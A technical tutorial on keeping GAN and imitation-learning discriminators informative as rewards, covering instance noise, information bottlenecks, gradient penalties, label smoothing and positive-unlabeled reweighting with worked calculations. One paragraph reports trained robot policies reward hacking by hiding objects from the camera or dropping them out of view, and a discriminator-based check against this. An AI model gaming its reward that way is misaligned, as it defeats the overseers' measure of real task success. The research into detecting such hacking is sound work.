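Input noise, also called instance noise, means adding random numbers to reference and generated outputs before the discriminator receives them. If real and generated images lie on two thin sheets that hardly touch, the noise thickens both sheets until they overlap, so no discriminator can separate them perfectly.

The amount of noise needed depends on the distance between the distributions. In the earlier example with the bell curves N(0,1) and N(6,1), noise with standard deviation s raises both variances from 1 to 1 + s², so the ideal logit becomes (18 − 6x)/(1 + s²). The table shows the size of the slope of log(1 − D), the generator's loss in the original GAN game, at the center of the generated samples. The last column gives the same slope after the generator has moved most of the way to the real distribution N(0,1), reaching N(0.5,1).

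| Noise (standard deviation) | D at x = 6 | Slope at x = 6 | Slope once the generator reaches N(0.5,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000015 | 0.00000009 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000006 | 0.000003 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.062 | 0.007 |

Noise of 0.5 is almost useless while the curves are six units apart. Noise of 6 gives the strongest signal at the start, but near the end it removes about 97 per cent of the slope the generator would have without noise. Developers therefore often start with a lot of noise and reduce it as the generator improves.

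Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, regularized the discriminator when training simulated robots. They treated high discriminator accuracy as the first sign of unstable training and found that adding Gaussian noise to the discriminator's inputs helped most to keep the reward smooth.

NEAR, a method by Diwan and colleagues, adjusts the noise level according to the policy's progress. It learns rewards for a series of noise levels before the policy starts training. The policy begins with the widest level, which has to be wide enough to cover the worst movements it is likely to make. It moves to a narrower level when its reward has risen by a set fraction, and back to a wider one if its reward falls by the same fraction.

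Gaussian noise suits pixels and joint angles better than text. For a text discriminator, a developer could add the noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network, or randomly delete and replace words. But a small change to an embedding may not correspond to any change in wording, and replacing one word can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### An information limit

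A discriminator can also learn to get around noise. For example, if the noise is added to a hidden layer, the network can make that layer's values so large that the noise hardly matters. The method in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) prevents this by limiting how much information passes through the noisy layer.

An encoder turns each output x into a bell curve over codes, and the classifier receives a random code z from that curve. Training keeps the average KL divergence between these curves and a standard bell curve below a budget:

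E[ KL( E(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) ) ] ≤ I_c.

The left-hand side is an upper limit on the information that the code carries about the output. A classifier needs one bit to tell two equally common classes apart without error, so it cannot classify the codes perfectly if the budget is below one bit. Peng and colleagues set the budget to 0.5 for all their imitation tasks. A multiplier β weights the penalty, rising when the discriminator exceeds the budget and falling when the discriminator stays below it.

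Discriminators trained to separate two Gaussians showed the effect. Without the bottleneck, the discriminator learned a sharp boundary with almost no slope on either side. Tightening the budget widened the boundary into a gradual transition, which gave the generator a usable gradient over much more of the space.

A small calculation shows how the KL budget can lower the discriminator's confidence and still leave the reward flat. Suppose the encoder maps every reference output to N(1,1) and every policy output to N(−1,1), each with a KL divergence of exactly 0.5 from N(0,1). The best classifier of these codes has the logit 2z, which is −2 at the center of the policy's codes, so D is 0.12 there even if the original outputs are perfectly separable. But this encoder gives all the policy's outputs the same code, so they all get 0.12. A real encoder is usually a fairly smooth function, so better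 outputs may land closer to the reference codes, but the constraint doesn't guarantee this.

The imitation experiments suggest that this often works in practice. A simulated humanoid had to copy a skill from a single recording of a human performer. The table shows its average joint-angle error in radians. The "no regularizer" row gives results for the same network without the additions.

| Discriminator | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
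|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| Input noise | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| Noise in the last hidden layer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward, no discriminator | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

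The experiments used only three random seeds for each learned reward, but the bottleneck's advantage is large on every skill except running, which was easy for all the methods. The cartwheel and the run were slightly worse with input noise than with no regularizer. In a harder test, the humanoid had to learn to run from 64 × 64 pixel video. It succeeded only with the bottleneck, and the discriminator with the bottleneck tended to have much larger gradients than the unregularized one.

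Some of the bottleneck's gain may depend on the choice of reward. Peng and colleagues used −log(1 − D), whose slope rises from 0.00005 at a logit of −10 to 0.12 at −2, so raising the logits towards zero makes this reward much steeper. The bottleneck might have helped less with a logit reward, whose slope is constant.

Too tight a constraint also harmed the final policy. When Peng and colleagues fixed β at a high value instead of adjusting it, the policy learned faster at first but ended up worse. When β was too low, the results were the same as without the bottleneck. The policy cannot learn details that the discriminator has discarded, and a code with very little capacity may record that a body is roughly upright but not the angle of its ankle.

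### Limits on the slope

A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's training loss based on the slope of its output with respect to its input. Some versions penalize any slope, while others penalize only the slope's difference from 1. Spectral normalization also limits the slope, by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Both methods share the idea behind the Wasserstein critic's slope limit, but developers can use them with an ordinary classifier.

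With a slope limit of 1, the best logit for the two original bell curves is 3 − x instead of 18 − 6x. Generated samples at x = 5 and x = 7 then get logits of −2 and −4 instead of −12 and −24, and probabilities of 0.12 and 0.02 instead of values below 0.00001. This gives a clear signal to a policy trained on the probability. It doesn't help a policy trained on standardized logits in this example, because the limit divides every difference between logits by six and standardization cancels that factor. Unlike the discriminator in this example, a real unregularized network can have a steep jump at the boundary and be nearly flat everywhere else, even in its logits. A slope limit forces it to spread the change over the whole distance between the classes.

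Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control*, found a gradient penalty essential. Without it, the discriminators easily recognized the simulated character's movements, the reward stayed very low, and the policy learned almost nothing. The reward was the average of 32 discriminators' scores, each clipped to between −1 and 1. The clipping probably made the penalty more important, since steep discriminators can push every movement's score below −1, where clipping makes the scores identical.

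They also varied the number of discriminators, which shared all layers except the last. With one or eight, the policy did not learn effectively. With 64, the discriminators were so hard to train that they missed small errors in the character's poses. Changing what the discriminators could observe had similar effects. Discriminators that received the speed of each limb as well as its position could reject movements that looked almost right, and the rewards fell. Those that received only joint angles missed poses that looked clearly wrong.

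A slope limit treats all input directions alike, so its usefulness depends on how the developer represents the outputs. For limb positions, a small change in the input is usually a small change in the movement. For text, the penalty would have to apply to embeddings, where distance is only loosely related to quality. Spectral normalization also limits the slope with respect to embeddings, but a developer can add it without choosing which inputs to penalize.

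### R3GAN

In current GAN practice, gradient penalties matter at least as much for preventing explosions as for preventing flatness. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents R3GAN, an image generator built without most of the tricks accumulated in earlier systems. Its discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, using essentially the same pairwise loss as the discriminator of Chi and colleagues. It also has two gradient penalties, R1 and R2, which push its slope towards zero on real and generated images respectively.

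Huang and colleagues tested the parts on StackedMNIST, a set of images made from handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common types.

| Loss | Types generated | Reverse KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | training diverged | – |

In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient on generated images exploded. Huang and colleagues think that early in training, when real and generated images are far apart, a penalty on real images does little to control a powerful discriminator away from those images. Making R1 stronger or weaker did not help the pairwise loss. However, StyleGAN used R1 alone successfully for years, and a stripped-down StyleGAN2 in the same paper also trained stably with it on photographs of faces.

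The new loss improved image quality only slightly on its own. On the face photographs, it lowered the FID, a measure of the difference between real and generated images, from 12.46 to 11.65. Updating the networks then lowered it to 7.05, slightly better than the full StyleGAN2 at 7.52. With longer training and tuned settings, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. The penalties helped mainly by keeping training stable enough for the developers to use better networks.

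Gradient penalties are closely related to input noise. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for an ordinary GAN loss, R1 approximates adding Gaussian noise to the real images and R2 approximates adding it to the generated ones. Like noise, a penalty strong enough to smooth a large gap can also hide small differences later, so a developer can weaken it over time. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) uses both penalties in a GAN baseline for predicting future states and lowers their weight from 0.05 to 0.005 during training.

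The target is zero because the discriminator should have no slope once the generator matches the data. Any slope would push the generator away again, as happens with a penalty that draws the slope towards 1. But before the generator matches the data, a very strong zero-centered penalty makes the discriminator nearly constant, which flattens the reward just as overconfidence does.

### Memorization and a large comparison

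A discriminator with few reference examples can memorize them. It then gives low scores to everything else, including excellent outputs, and the policy learns little from it. Augmentation makes memorization harder by changing the examples at random each time, for instance by cropping or shifting images. The developer has to apply the same kinds of changes to the policy's outputs, or the discriminator will learn to recognize the reference examples by the changes. Dropout, which switches off random inputs and hidden units during training, and weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights, also discourage memorization. A developer can check for memorization by comparing the discriminator's scores on the reference examples it trained on with its scores on held-out ones.

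Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) compared seven regularizers on ten simulated robot tasks in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a study in which they trained more than 500,000 policies. Each task had only 11 demonstrations. In most runs, they chose every setting at random so that a regularizer could not perform best just because the other settings happened to suit it.

Spectral normalization did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were only slightly worse and performed about equally well. This surprised the researchers, who had not seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation. Dropout and weight decay both needed unusually strong settings, and the best dropout rates were 50 per cent for inputs and 75 per cent for hidden units. Mixup, which trains the discriminator on blends of two examples and of their labels, was the only regularizer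 that resembled augmentation.

On the four easiest tasks, a well-tuned discriminator did about as well without a regularizer as with one, including on some tasks for which an earlier study had concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary. Regularization mattered more for a humanoid and a five-fingered robot hand, and most for the two tasks with human demonstrations. On those two, a positive-unlabeled loss, which the next section covers, worked best.

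Lowering the discriminator's learning rate can partly replace regularization. Without a regularizer, the discriminator did best at a learning rate of 0.000001, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Discriminators trained with spectral normalization, dropout or gradient penalties were much less sensitive to the rate. An experiment that adds a regularizer but keeps the learning rate fixed can therefore exaggerate how much the regularizer helps.

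Orsini and colleagues also compared reward functions, and saturation alone does not easily explain the results. The logit did best with demonstrations from trained policies, but −log(1 − D) did best with human demonstrations, although it is nearly flat when the discriminator rejects everything. Perhaps well-regularized discriminators rarely became that confident. Orsini and colleagues suggest another reason, that −log(1 − D) corresponds to a bounded divergence. A robot may be unable to reproduce human movements exactly, and a bounded divergence limits the penalty for any one mismatch.

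### Smoothed targets

With label smoothing, the discriminator trains towards a target a on reference outputs and a lower target b on the policy's outputs, instead of 1 and 0. As before, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the reference and the policy. The part of the discriminator's objective that concerns x is then

p·[a log D + (1 − a) log(1 − D)] + q·[b log D + (1 − b) log(1 − D)].

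Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D_smooth = (a·p + b·q)/(p + q) = b + (a − b)·D*,

where D* = p/(p + q) is the ideal discriminator without smoothing. Smoothing therefore squeezes all the probabilities into the range from b to a and keeps them in the same order. If the reward is the probability and GRPO standardizes it, subtracting the mean removes b and dividing by the standard deviation removes a − b. The advantages are exactly the same as without smoothing.

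Other reward functions behave differently. The next table gives the difference in reward between two outputs that the unsmoothed discriminator scores at 0.0001 and 0.01.

| Reward | No smoothing | Targets 0.9 and 0 | Targets 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.0099 | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.0099 | 0.0090 | 0.0088 |
| log D | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.076 |
| Logit | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.085 |

One-sided smoothing, in which b is zero, multiplies every probability by a. This adds the constant log a to log D, which has no effect on the advantages. The logit also hardly changes when D is small. Two-sided smoothing almost eliminates the difference in both log D and the logit, because the two probabilities become 0.10008 and 0.108.

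Two-sided smoothing moves the logits of the four drafts discussed earlier from −10, −9, −8 and −6 to between −2.197 and −2.175. After standardization, the smoothed logits give the same advantages as the raw probabilities did. A developer who chose the logit to preserve the spacing of the scores would lose that spacing by smoothing both sides.

The developer can in theory undo the smoothing by computing (D_smooth − b)/(a − b), but small errors make this unreliable. The smoothed scores of the first and third drafts differ by only 0.0002, so an error of 0.001 in either could reverse their order.

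### Why smooth only one side?

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) recommended smoothing only the positive targets in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*. If the negative targets are also smoothed, from 0 to b, the numerator of the ideal discriminator gains a term b·q, where q is the density of generated samples. This term dominates where real data are very rare and generated samples are common. They argued that the discriminator then doesn't push bad samples there towards the data.

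The argument holds for the log D loss but not for every reward. For the bell curves six units apart, the slope of log D at x = 6 is about 6 without smoothing or with one-sided smoothing, but falls to about 0.0000007 with targets of 0.9 and 0.1. The slope of D itself is tiny in all three cases, so one-sided smoothing would not help a policy trained with D as its reward.

*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) describes a further danger of using smoothed targets in the generator's loss as well. Under the original GAN loss, the generator is trained to maximize the discriminator's loss on generated samples. If the target for those samples is 0.1, this loss is smallest at D = 0.1 and grows in both directions. The generator therefore pushes a sample with D = 0.05 towards 0, and gets no gradient from a sample with D = 0.1. A generator trained to raise log D towards a smoothed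 target avoids this problem because it moves D towards the target from either side.

The same mistake is easy to make with a policy gradient. Suppose a developer uses the discriminator's smoothed loss on each output as the reward. An output with D = 0.2 gets a reward of 0.36, and an output with D = 0.01 gets 0.47, so training favors the output the discriminator rates as less likely to be real. The developer can avoid this by smoothing only the discriminator's training targets and computing the reward from D in the usual way.

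### What smoothing does with limited data

Smoothing adds no information to the ideal discriminator, so any improvement must come from how a real network learns from limited data. Smoothing plausibly helps because it discourages memorizing reference outputs to score them ever higher. Without it, the logits of easily separated examples keep growing. With a target of 0.9, the loss on a reference output is lowest at a logit of log 9, or about 2.2, and rises beyond that.

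But one-sided smoothing doesn't limit the discriminator's confidence on the policy's outputs, which is where flat rewards usually begin. The target for those outputs is still 0, so training keeps pushing their logits down. Two-sided smoothing does limit this confidence, but it can also flatten the reward. If the discriminator can recognize all the policy's outputs, the loss is lowest when each has a logit of exactly −2.2. Training then pushes the logits toward that value, removing the differences between them that the policy needs. Without smoothing, training mostly leaves those differences alone once the logits are far below zero.

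Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found a similar loss of information in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), which studied distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher's output probabilities. Label smoothing often made the teacher more accurate, but students learned less from that teacher. Smoothing pulled examples of the same class into tight clusters, which erased information about how closely each example resembled the other classes. Since a policy's outputs all belong to one class, the same clustering could make a reward less informative, though their experiments did not involve policies.

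Sønderby and colleagues had another objection to one-sided smoothing, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022). When two distributions do not overlap, many different discriminators separate them almost perfectly, and training may find a different one from each random start. Smoothing penalizes all of them equally, so it does not steer training toward one with a useful slope. Sønderby and colleagues preferred input noise because it makes the distributions overlap and leaves a single best discriminator.

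The comparison by Orsini and colleagues included an entropy bonus, which rewards the discriminator for giving probabilities closer to 0.5. Like label smoothing, it changes only the loss, not the network itself. The entropy bonus did worse overall than spectral normalization, dropout and weight decay, and, like the unregularized discriminator, it needed a very low learning rate. This is only indirect evidence about smoothing, but it fits the theory that reducing confidence at the output is not enough.

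### Smoothed preference losses

Reward models can use smoothing too. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a language model to read two answers to a prompt and predict which one people prefer. They showed that smoothing by an amount ε turns the loss on a pair into

−log σ(d) + ε·d,

where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the preferred answer's logit minus the other answer's. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which always favors a larger margin. The second term charges for the margin. The two balance when σ(d) = 1 − ε, so the best margin for a pair that people always rank the same way is log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε = 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used, this is log 9, or about 2.2. Without smoothing, the best margin is infinite.

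Smoothing narrows the margin more for clear preferences than for close ones. The next table gives the ideal margin for different levels of agreement among the people comparing the answers.

| Share who prefer the better answer | Margin without smoothing | Margin with 10% smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 |
| 100% | infinite | 2.20 |

The cap applies to each pair, so it does not strictly limit the range of a reward model that scores each answer separately. Suppose people always rank three answers in the same order, and all three pairs appear equally often in the training data. With 10 per cent smoothing, the loss is lowest when adjacent answers score about 1.6 apart, which puts the first and last about 3.3 apart. That margin exceeds 2.2 because shrinking it would move the other two margins further below 2.2.

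Shrinking the margins works against the suggestion by Razin and colleagues that reward models should train for larger margins to increase reward variance. Standardizing the rewards would undo a proportional reduction in all the margins, but smoothing also changes their relative sizes. Suppose the best of three answers beats the second by 4.6 and the second beats the third by 0.41. If smoothing reduces these gaps to 2.11 and 0.32, the larger gap falls from about 11 times the smaller one to under 7 times. The policy would then learn slightly more from the close comparison, which is useful if the reward model gets close comparisons right.

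GRAM returns a probability instead of an unbounded score. It compares each answer with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities that the answer is better. In the ideal case, smoothing only squeezes this reward into the range from 0.1 to 0.9, so standardized advantages stay the same. If all the policy's answers clearly beat the reference response, their rewards will be close together with or without smoothing. A stronger reference response would separate them better.

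Wang and colleagues call label smoothing critical to training their reward model, GRAM, although they note that it has made language models worse in other work. Built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRAM was 11.0 points more accurate on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model and 5.1 points more accurate than an ordinary generative one. Those gains include the effect of a separate first stage, in which the model learned to write pairs of answers without any preference labels. RewardBench also measures ranking accuracy, not reward variance.

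## Positive-unlabeled reweighting

Regularization and label smoothing keep the usual labels, with every reference output positive and every policy output negative. Those labels become less accurate as the policy improves. Suppose a robot arm is learning from expert recordings to lift an object, and now succeeds in six of ten attempts. The discriminator is still trained to give the six successes low scores, although they show the same thing as the recordings. It can do this only by using some other difference, such as the lighting in the camera image. But a discriminator that relies on lighting also gives the four failures low scores, so all ten attempts score nearly the same.

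Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argued that such shortcuts come largely from the labels. They treated the policy's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning can train a classifier from known positives and such a mixture if the developer supplies the class prior η, the share of positives in the mixture.

### Estimating the loss on unlabeled failures

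As before, p is the reference distribution and q is the policy's distribution. PU learning assumes that

q(x) = η·p(x) + (1 − η)·n(x),

where n is the distribution of failures. If someone had labeled the failures, the discriminator could minimize the ordinary cross-entropy

η·E_p[−log D] + (1 − η)·E_n[−log(1 − D)].

Nobody can sample from n directly, but the mixture formula gives (1 − η)·n = q − η·p. Substituting this into the second term gives the PU risk:

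η·E_p[−log D] + E_q[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_p[−log(1 − D)].

The middle term penalizes high scores on all the policy's outputs, including the successes. The last term uses the reference outputs to estimate how much of that penalty fell on successes, and removes that part.

The formula has a weakness that is easier to see in terms of the logit z. On a reference output, the first and last terms add up to −ηz, so the whole risk is

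E_q[log(1 + e^z)] − η·E_p[z].

Raising the logit of a reference output lowers this risk at the same rate no matter how high the logit already is, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy the benefit shrinks as the logit grows. A discriminator that can recognize the reference outputs, by memorizing them or by using a shortcut, can therefore push the PU risk towards minus infinity.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, proposed the standard correction. The last two terms of the PU risk together estimate the loss on failures, which cannot be negative, so they put a floor under that part:

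η·E_p[−log D] + max(0, E_q[−log(1 − D)] − η·E_p[−log(1 − D)]).

If the difference inside the brackets falls below zero on a batch, the algorithm takes a step that increases it. The step lowers the scores of the reference outputs and raises those of the unlabeled ones.

The robot arm example shows why both changes are necessary. Suppose one discriminator gives 0.99 to any attempt that lifts the object and 0.01 to any other. A second discriminator ignores the object and scores only the lighting, giving 0.99 to anything lit like the recordings and 0.01 to anything lit like the policy's attempts. The table shows their losses with η = 0.6.

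| Basis of the score | Ordinary cross-entropy | PU risk | PU risk with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the object is lifted | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lighting | 0.01 | −2.75 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training favors the discriminator that relies on lighting. The first discriminator could lower its loss to 0.53 by giving successful lifts 0.63 instead of 0.99, but that is still far worse than the lighting discriminator's loss. The uncorrected PU risk also favors the lighting discriminator. With the correction, the two discriminators have about equal risk, and the reversed step pushes the discriminator away from the lighting solution.

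In an experiment with handwritten digits, Kiryo and colleagues trained a network on 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. Without the correction, its estimated risk on the training data fell below zero while its performance on new images did not improve. The corrected method ended with the lowest test risk of those compared. On four larger tasks with 1,000 positives each, it beat an ordinary classifier trained with limited negatives on three and matched it on the fourth. These experiments used a bounded loss, which limited how far the risk could fall below zero. Cross-entropy, which most discriminators use, is unbounded and sets no such limit.

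### What changes in the ideal scores

The part of the PU risk that concerns a single output x is

−η·p(x) log D(x) − (q(x) − η·p(x)) log(1 − D(x)).

Where q(x) exceeds η·p(x), setting the derivative to zero gives

D(x) = η·p(x)/q(x).

If the mixture assumption holds, this is the probability that x is a success. Where q(x) is smaller than η·p(x), the second coefficient changes sign and the risk falls without limit as D approaches 1. With the correct η and unlimited data, q is never smaller than η·p, but in a finite sample most reference outputs have no exact match among the policy's outputs, so a flexible network can behave as if q were zero there. The correction guards against the unbounded fall in risk that would result.

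The next table compares the ideal scores for outputs with three density ratios, p/q.

| Discriminator | Ratio 0.02 | Ratio 0.2 | Ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.020 | 0.167 | 0.60 |
| PU, η = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| PU, η = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| PU, η = 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.18 | 1 |

All four discriminators rank the outputs in the same order. If the three outputs formed a GRPO group, the ordinary scores would give advantages of −0.98, −0.39 and +1.37, and the PU scores at η = 0.5 would give −0.84, −0.57 and +1.41, so the policy would learn almost the same thing from either. An ideal PU discriminator also does not help with outputs that an ordinary one confidently rejects, and at η = 0.5 it halves their scores. Any large benefit from PU learning must therefore come from the way real networks saturate and overfit.

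A high η can also create ties among the highest-scoring outputs. The score reaches its maximum of 1 at a ratio of 1/η, so with η = 0.9 every output with a ratio above 1.11 gets the same score.

The mixture assumption is strict because it requires the policy's successes to have the same distribution as the reference outputs. Suppose the expert lifts the object from the left half the time and from the right half the time, while the policy always lifts it from the left and never fails. The density ratio of the policy's attempts is 0.5, so with η = 0.5 they all get 0.25, as if the policy failed three times in four. Similarly, human writers may almost never produce a good story written in a model's own vocabulary, so PU learning would give that story a score near zero.

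### A policy that never succeeds

If the policy has produced nothing like the reference outputs, p is zero at every output it has produced. The ideal score for each of these outputs is therefore zero, with or without PU learning. The true η is also zero, which removes the reference outputs from the risk, and a discriminator that scores every output 0 minimizes the remaining terms.

A developer who sets η = 0.5 anyway will get a different result, but only because of the correction. Suppose the discriminator gives every reference output a logit of 5. The correction reverses training whenever the average of log(1 + e^z) over the policy's outputs falls below 2.5. The discriminator can stay at that limit by giving every policy output a score of 0.92, or by giving half of them 0.993 and the rest almost 0. The loss does not depend on which half gets the high scores.

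Xu and Denil similarly describe the PU objective as a regularizer that encourages the discriminator to label some of the unlabeled data positive. Which data it labels positive depends on the network's inductive bias. A network that generalizes smoothly may label as positive the failures that look most like the demonstrations. This helps if those failures are closer to success, but a robot that poses beside the object without touching it may look similar too. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) raises a related objection, that minimizing these PU estimators, with or without the correction, penalizes negative examples too little.

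Robots have an advantage here because their discriminators usually score individual states instead of whole attempts. An arm that never lifts the object may still move its hand towards the object as the expert did, so some of its states are positive before any attempt succeeds. A discriminator that gives a language model's complete answer a single score has no intermediate states to reward.

### Lifting and stacking from camera images

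Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a two-legged walker forward, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with the arm. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, with 50 recordings each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminators received only camera images, which contain many irrelevant details, while the policies received compact measurements such as joint positions. This kept learning a reward separate from learning to act from images.

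On the walker, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, Ho and Ermon's plain generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) failed because its discriminator overfitted from the start. GAIL with heavy image augmentation learned to lift, but corrected PU learning was faster and ended near expert level. On stacking, the augmented GAIL discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million environment steps. PU learning did much better but did not reach the best possible performance. The PU discriminators used the same augmentation, so these gains were in addition to those from augmentation. The PU method also had an extra setting to tune, η, and used a different value for each task, chosen by search.

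Held-out demonstrations provide the most direct evidence about overfitting. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but accepted fewer and fewer held-out ones from the same expert, so it had partly memorized its training data. The PU discriminator accepted all of the held-out demonstrations and, like GAIL's, rejected held-out failures, which suggests that it had learned something about lifting.

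As training went on, the PU discriminator also classified a growing share of the policy's attempts as successful, and that share ended near the chosen η of 0.5. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than Xu and Denil suggest. The average of η·p/q over the policy's own outputs is η whenever q is at least η·p everywhere, so the loss pushes the average score towards η whatever the true success rate is.

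Another test included a deliberate shortcut. The demonstrations for lifting showed cube-shaped blocks near the target object, while the policy trained among longer blocks. A discriminator could perfectly separate demonstrations from policy images by the shape of these distractors. The corrected PU methods still outperformed their ordinary counterparts. An ideal PU discriminator would have given every policy image zero, because none could have come from the demonstrations. The improvement must therefore have come from the correction and the way the network generalizes, as in the lighting example.

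Xu and Denil also used PU learning against reward hacking. They trained a reward model on images with known rewards, then trained a PU discriminator to recognize images similar enough to those for the reward model's predictions to be reliable. If the discriminator scored an image 0.5 or lower, they set its reward to zero. Without this check, the stacking policy learned to hide all the objects from the camera, and the lifting policy kept earning high rewards after it had dropped the object out of view. An ordinary discriminator suppressed too many valid rewards. With η = 0.5, the PU version had the smallest prediction error on lifting, and the policy trained with it performed about as well as one trained on the true reward.

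The method's general risk formula is a safer starting point for reproducing it than the version written out for the logistic loss, which appears to swap the expert's and the policy's expectations inside the maximum.

### Image generators and other robots

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, applied the same idea to images, reasoning that some generated images are already as realistic as real ones. Their ideal discriminator is also η·p/q, and it outputs η for every image once the generator matches the data. They added the PU loss to four kinds of GAN, tested each on five image datasets, and improved the FID in 19 of the 20 comparisons. For a standard GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the FID fell from 43.4 to 31.0.

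The reported results use one random seed, so some of the smaller improvements may be due to chance. A relativistic loss, which scores real and generated images relative to each other, lowered the standard GAN's FID to 33.6 without treating any image as unlabeled. Much of the gain from reweighting may therefore come from stabilizing the discriminator, whatever the method.

In Orsini and colleagues' large comparison of regularizers, the PU loss did best on the two tasks with human demonstrations but not on the other eight. In those two tasks, the human operators could end a recording when they judged the task complete, while the policy always had to continue for 200 steps. No policy could match the recordings exactly, so a discriminator could keep rejecting it for reasons unrelated to success. PU learning should help in such cases, but two tasks are too few to confirm that this explains the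 result.

Like the entropy bonus, the PU loss changes only the discriminator's loss function and needed a very low learning rate. Orsini and colleagues also compared bounded and unbounded PU losses, presumably with and without the non-negative correction. The bounded loss did better on locomotion, but the unbounded loss did much better on robot-hand tasks. The correction may therefore matter less when the discriminator receives compact measurements, which offer fewer shortcuts than camera images.

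### Demonstrations of mixed quality

PU learning that treats the policy's outputs as unlabeled data assumes that all the demonstrations are good. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) introduces UID, a method for cases where some are not. UID reverses the roles by treating the demonstrations as the unlabeled mixture, and it assumes that a share α of them resembles the current policy. Early in training, the policy resembles the worst demonstrations, so subtracting that share should leave mostly the better ones to imitate.

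UID outperformed the methods it extended on three simulated locomotion tasks with two kinds of flawed demonstrations. The difference from GAIL was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in four of the six comparisons. UID also did best among five methods at fitting a nut onto a peg after training on ten human recordings, only three of which were optimal. Treating the policy's outputs as unlabeled, as Xu and Denil did, performed similarly to or worse than ordinary GAIL on the locomotion tasks. Wang, Du and Xu attribute this to the assumption that every demonstration is worth copying.

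The ideal ranking again stays the same, because minimizing the UID loss at a single point gives D = 1 − α·q/p, which rises with the density ratio p/q just as the ordinary score does. With α = 0.7, which usually worked best, the ideal score is zero for every ratio below 0.7. UID would therefore give a policy far from the demonstrations a flatter reward than an ordinary discriminator would. UID's advantage in the experiments must come from finite training, because in theory both methods end up copying the whole mixture, including the bad demonstrations.

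### Setting η as the policy improves

The correct η is near zero when training starts and rises as the policy begins to succeed. In the robot arm example, the true share was 0.6. If the developer sets η to that value, the difference that the correction checks is almost exactly zero for the discriminator that judges by success. If η is 0.5, the difference is +0.46, and training can still reduce it by finding reasons to reject some successes. If η is 0.7, the difference is −0.46, and the correction raises the scores of failures. If only one attempt in ten succeeds and η is 0.5, the difference is −1.83, and the pressure to accept failures is much stronger.

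Experiments with a fixed η show the same pattern. On the lifting task, Xu and Denil found that the discriminator classified all held-out recordings as failures when η was low and as successes when η was high. Only an η of 0.5 led it to classify both successes and failures correctly, and this value also produced the best policy. Their best settings were 0.25 for walking and 0.7 for stacking. Orsini and colleagues found that 0.7 worked well on most of their tasks.

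Small errors in η are probably safe, and a slight overestimate is better than an underestimate. Kiryo and colleagues varied the assumed prior from 80 to 120 per cent of its true value. Underestimates did more harm, and on one image dataset the 20 per cent overestimate worked best. They attribute this to the correction acting more often when the prior is higher, which reduces overfitting. But during policy training the true share might rise from 1 to 90 per cent, so any fixed η would at some point be wrong by far more than 20 per cent.

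Guo and colleagues tried raising η on a schedule when generating images of cats. They compared a slow rise from 0.1 to 0.7, a faster rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and fixed values of 0.3 and 0.5. The faster rise gave the worst average results. The fixed value of 0.5 was worst early on, as the calculation for the robot arm would suggest, but finished best despite large fluctuations. Raising η therefore doesn't always help, and raising it faster than the generator improves can do harm.

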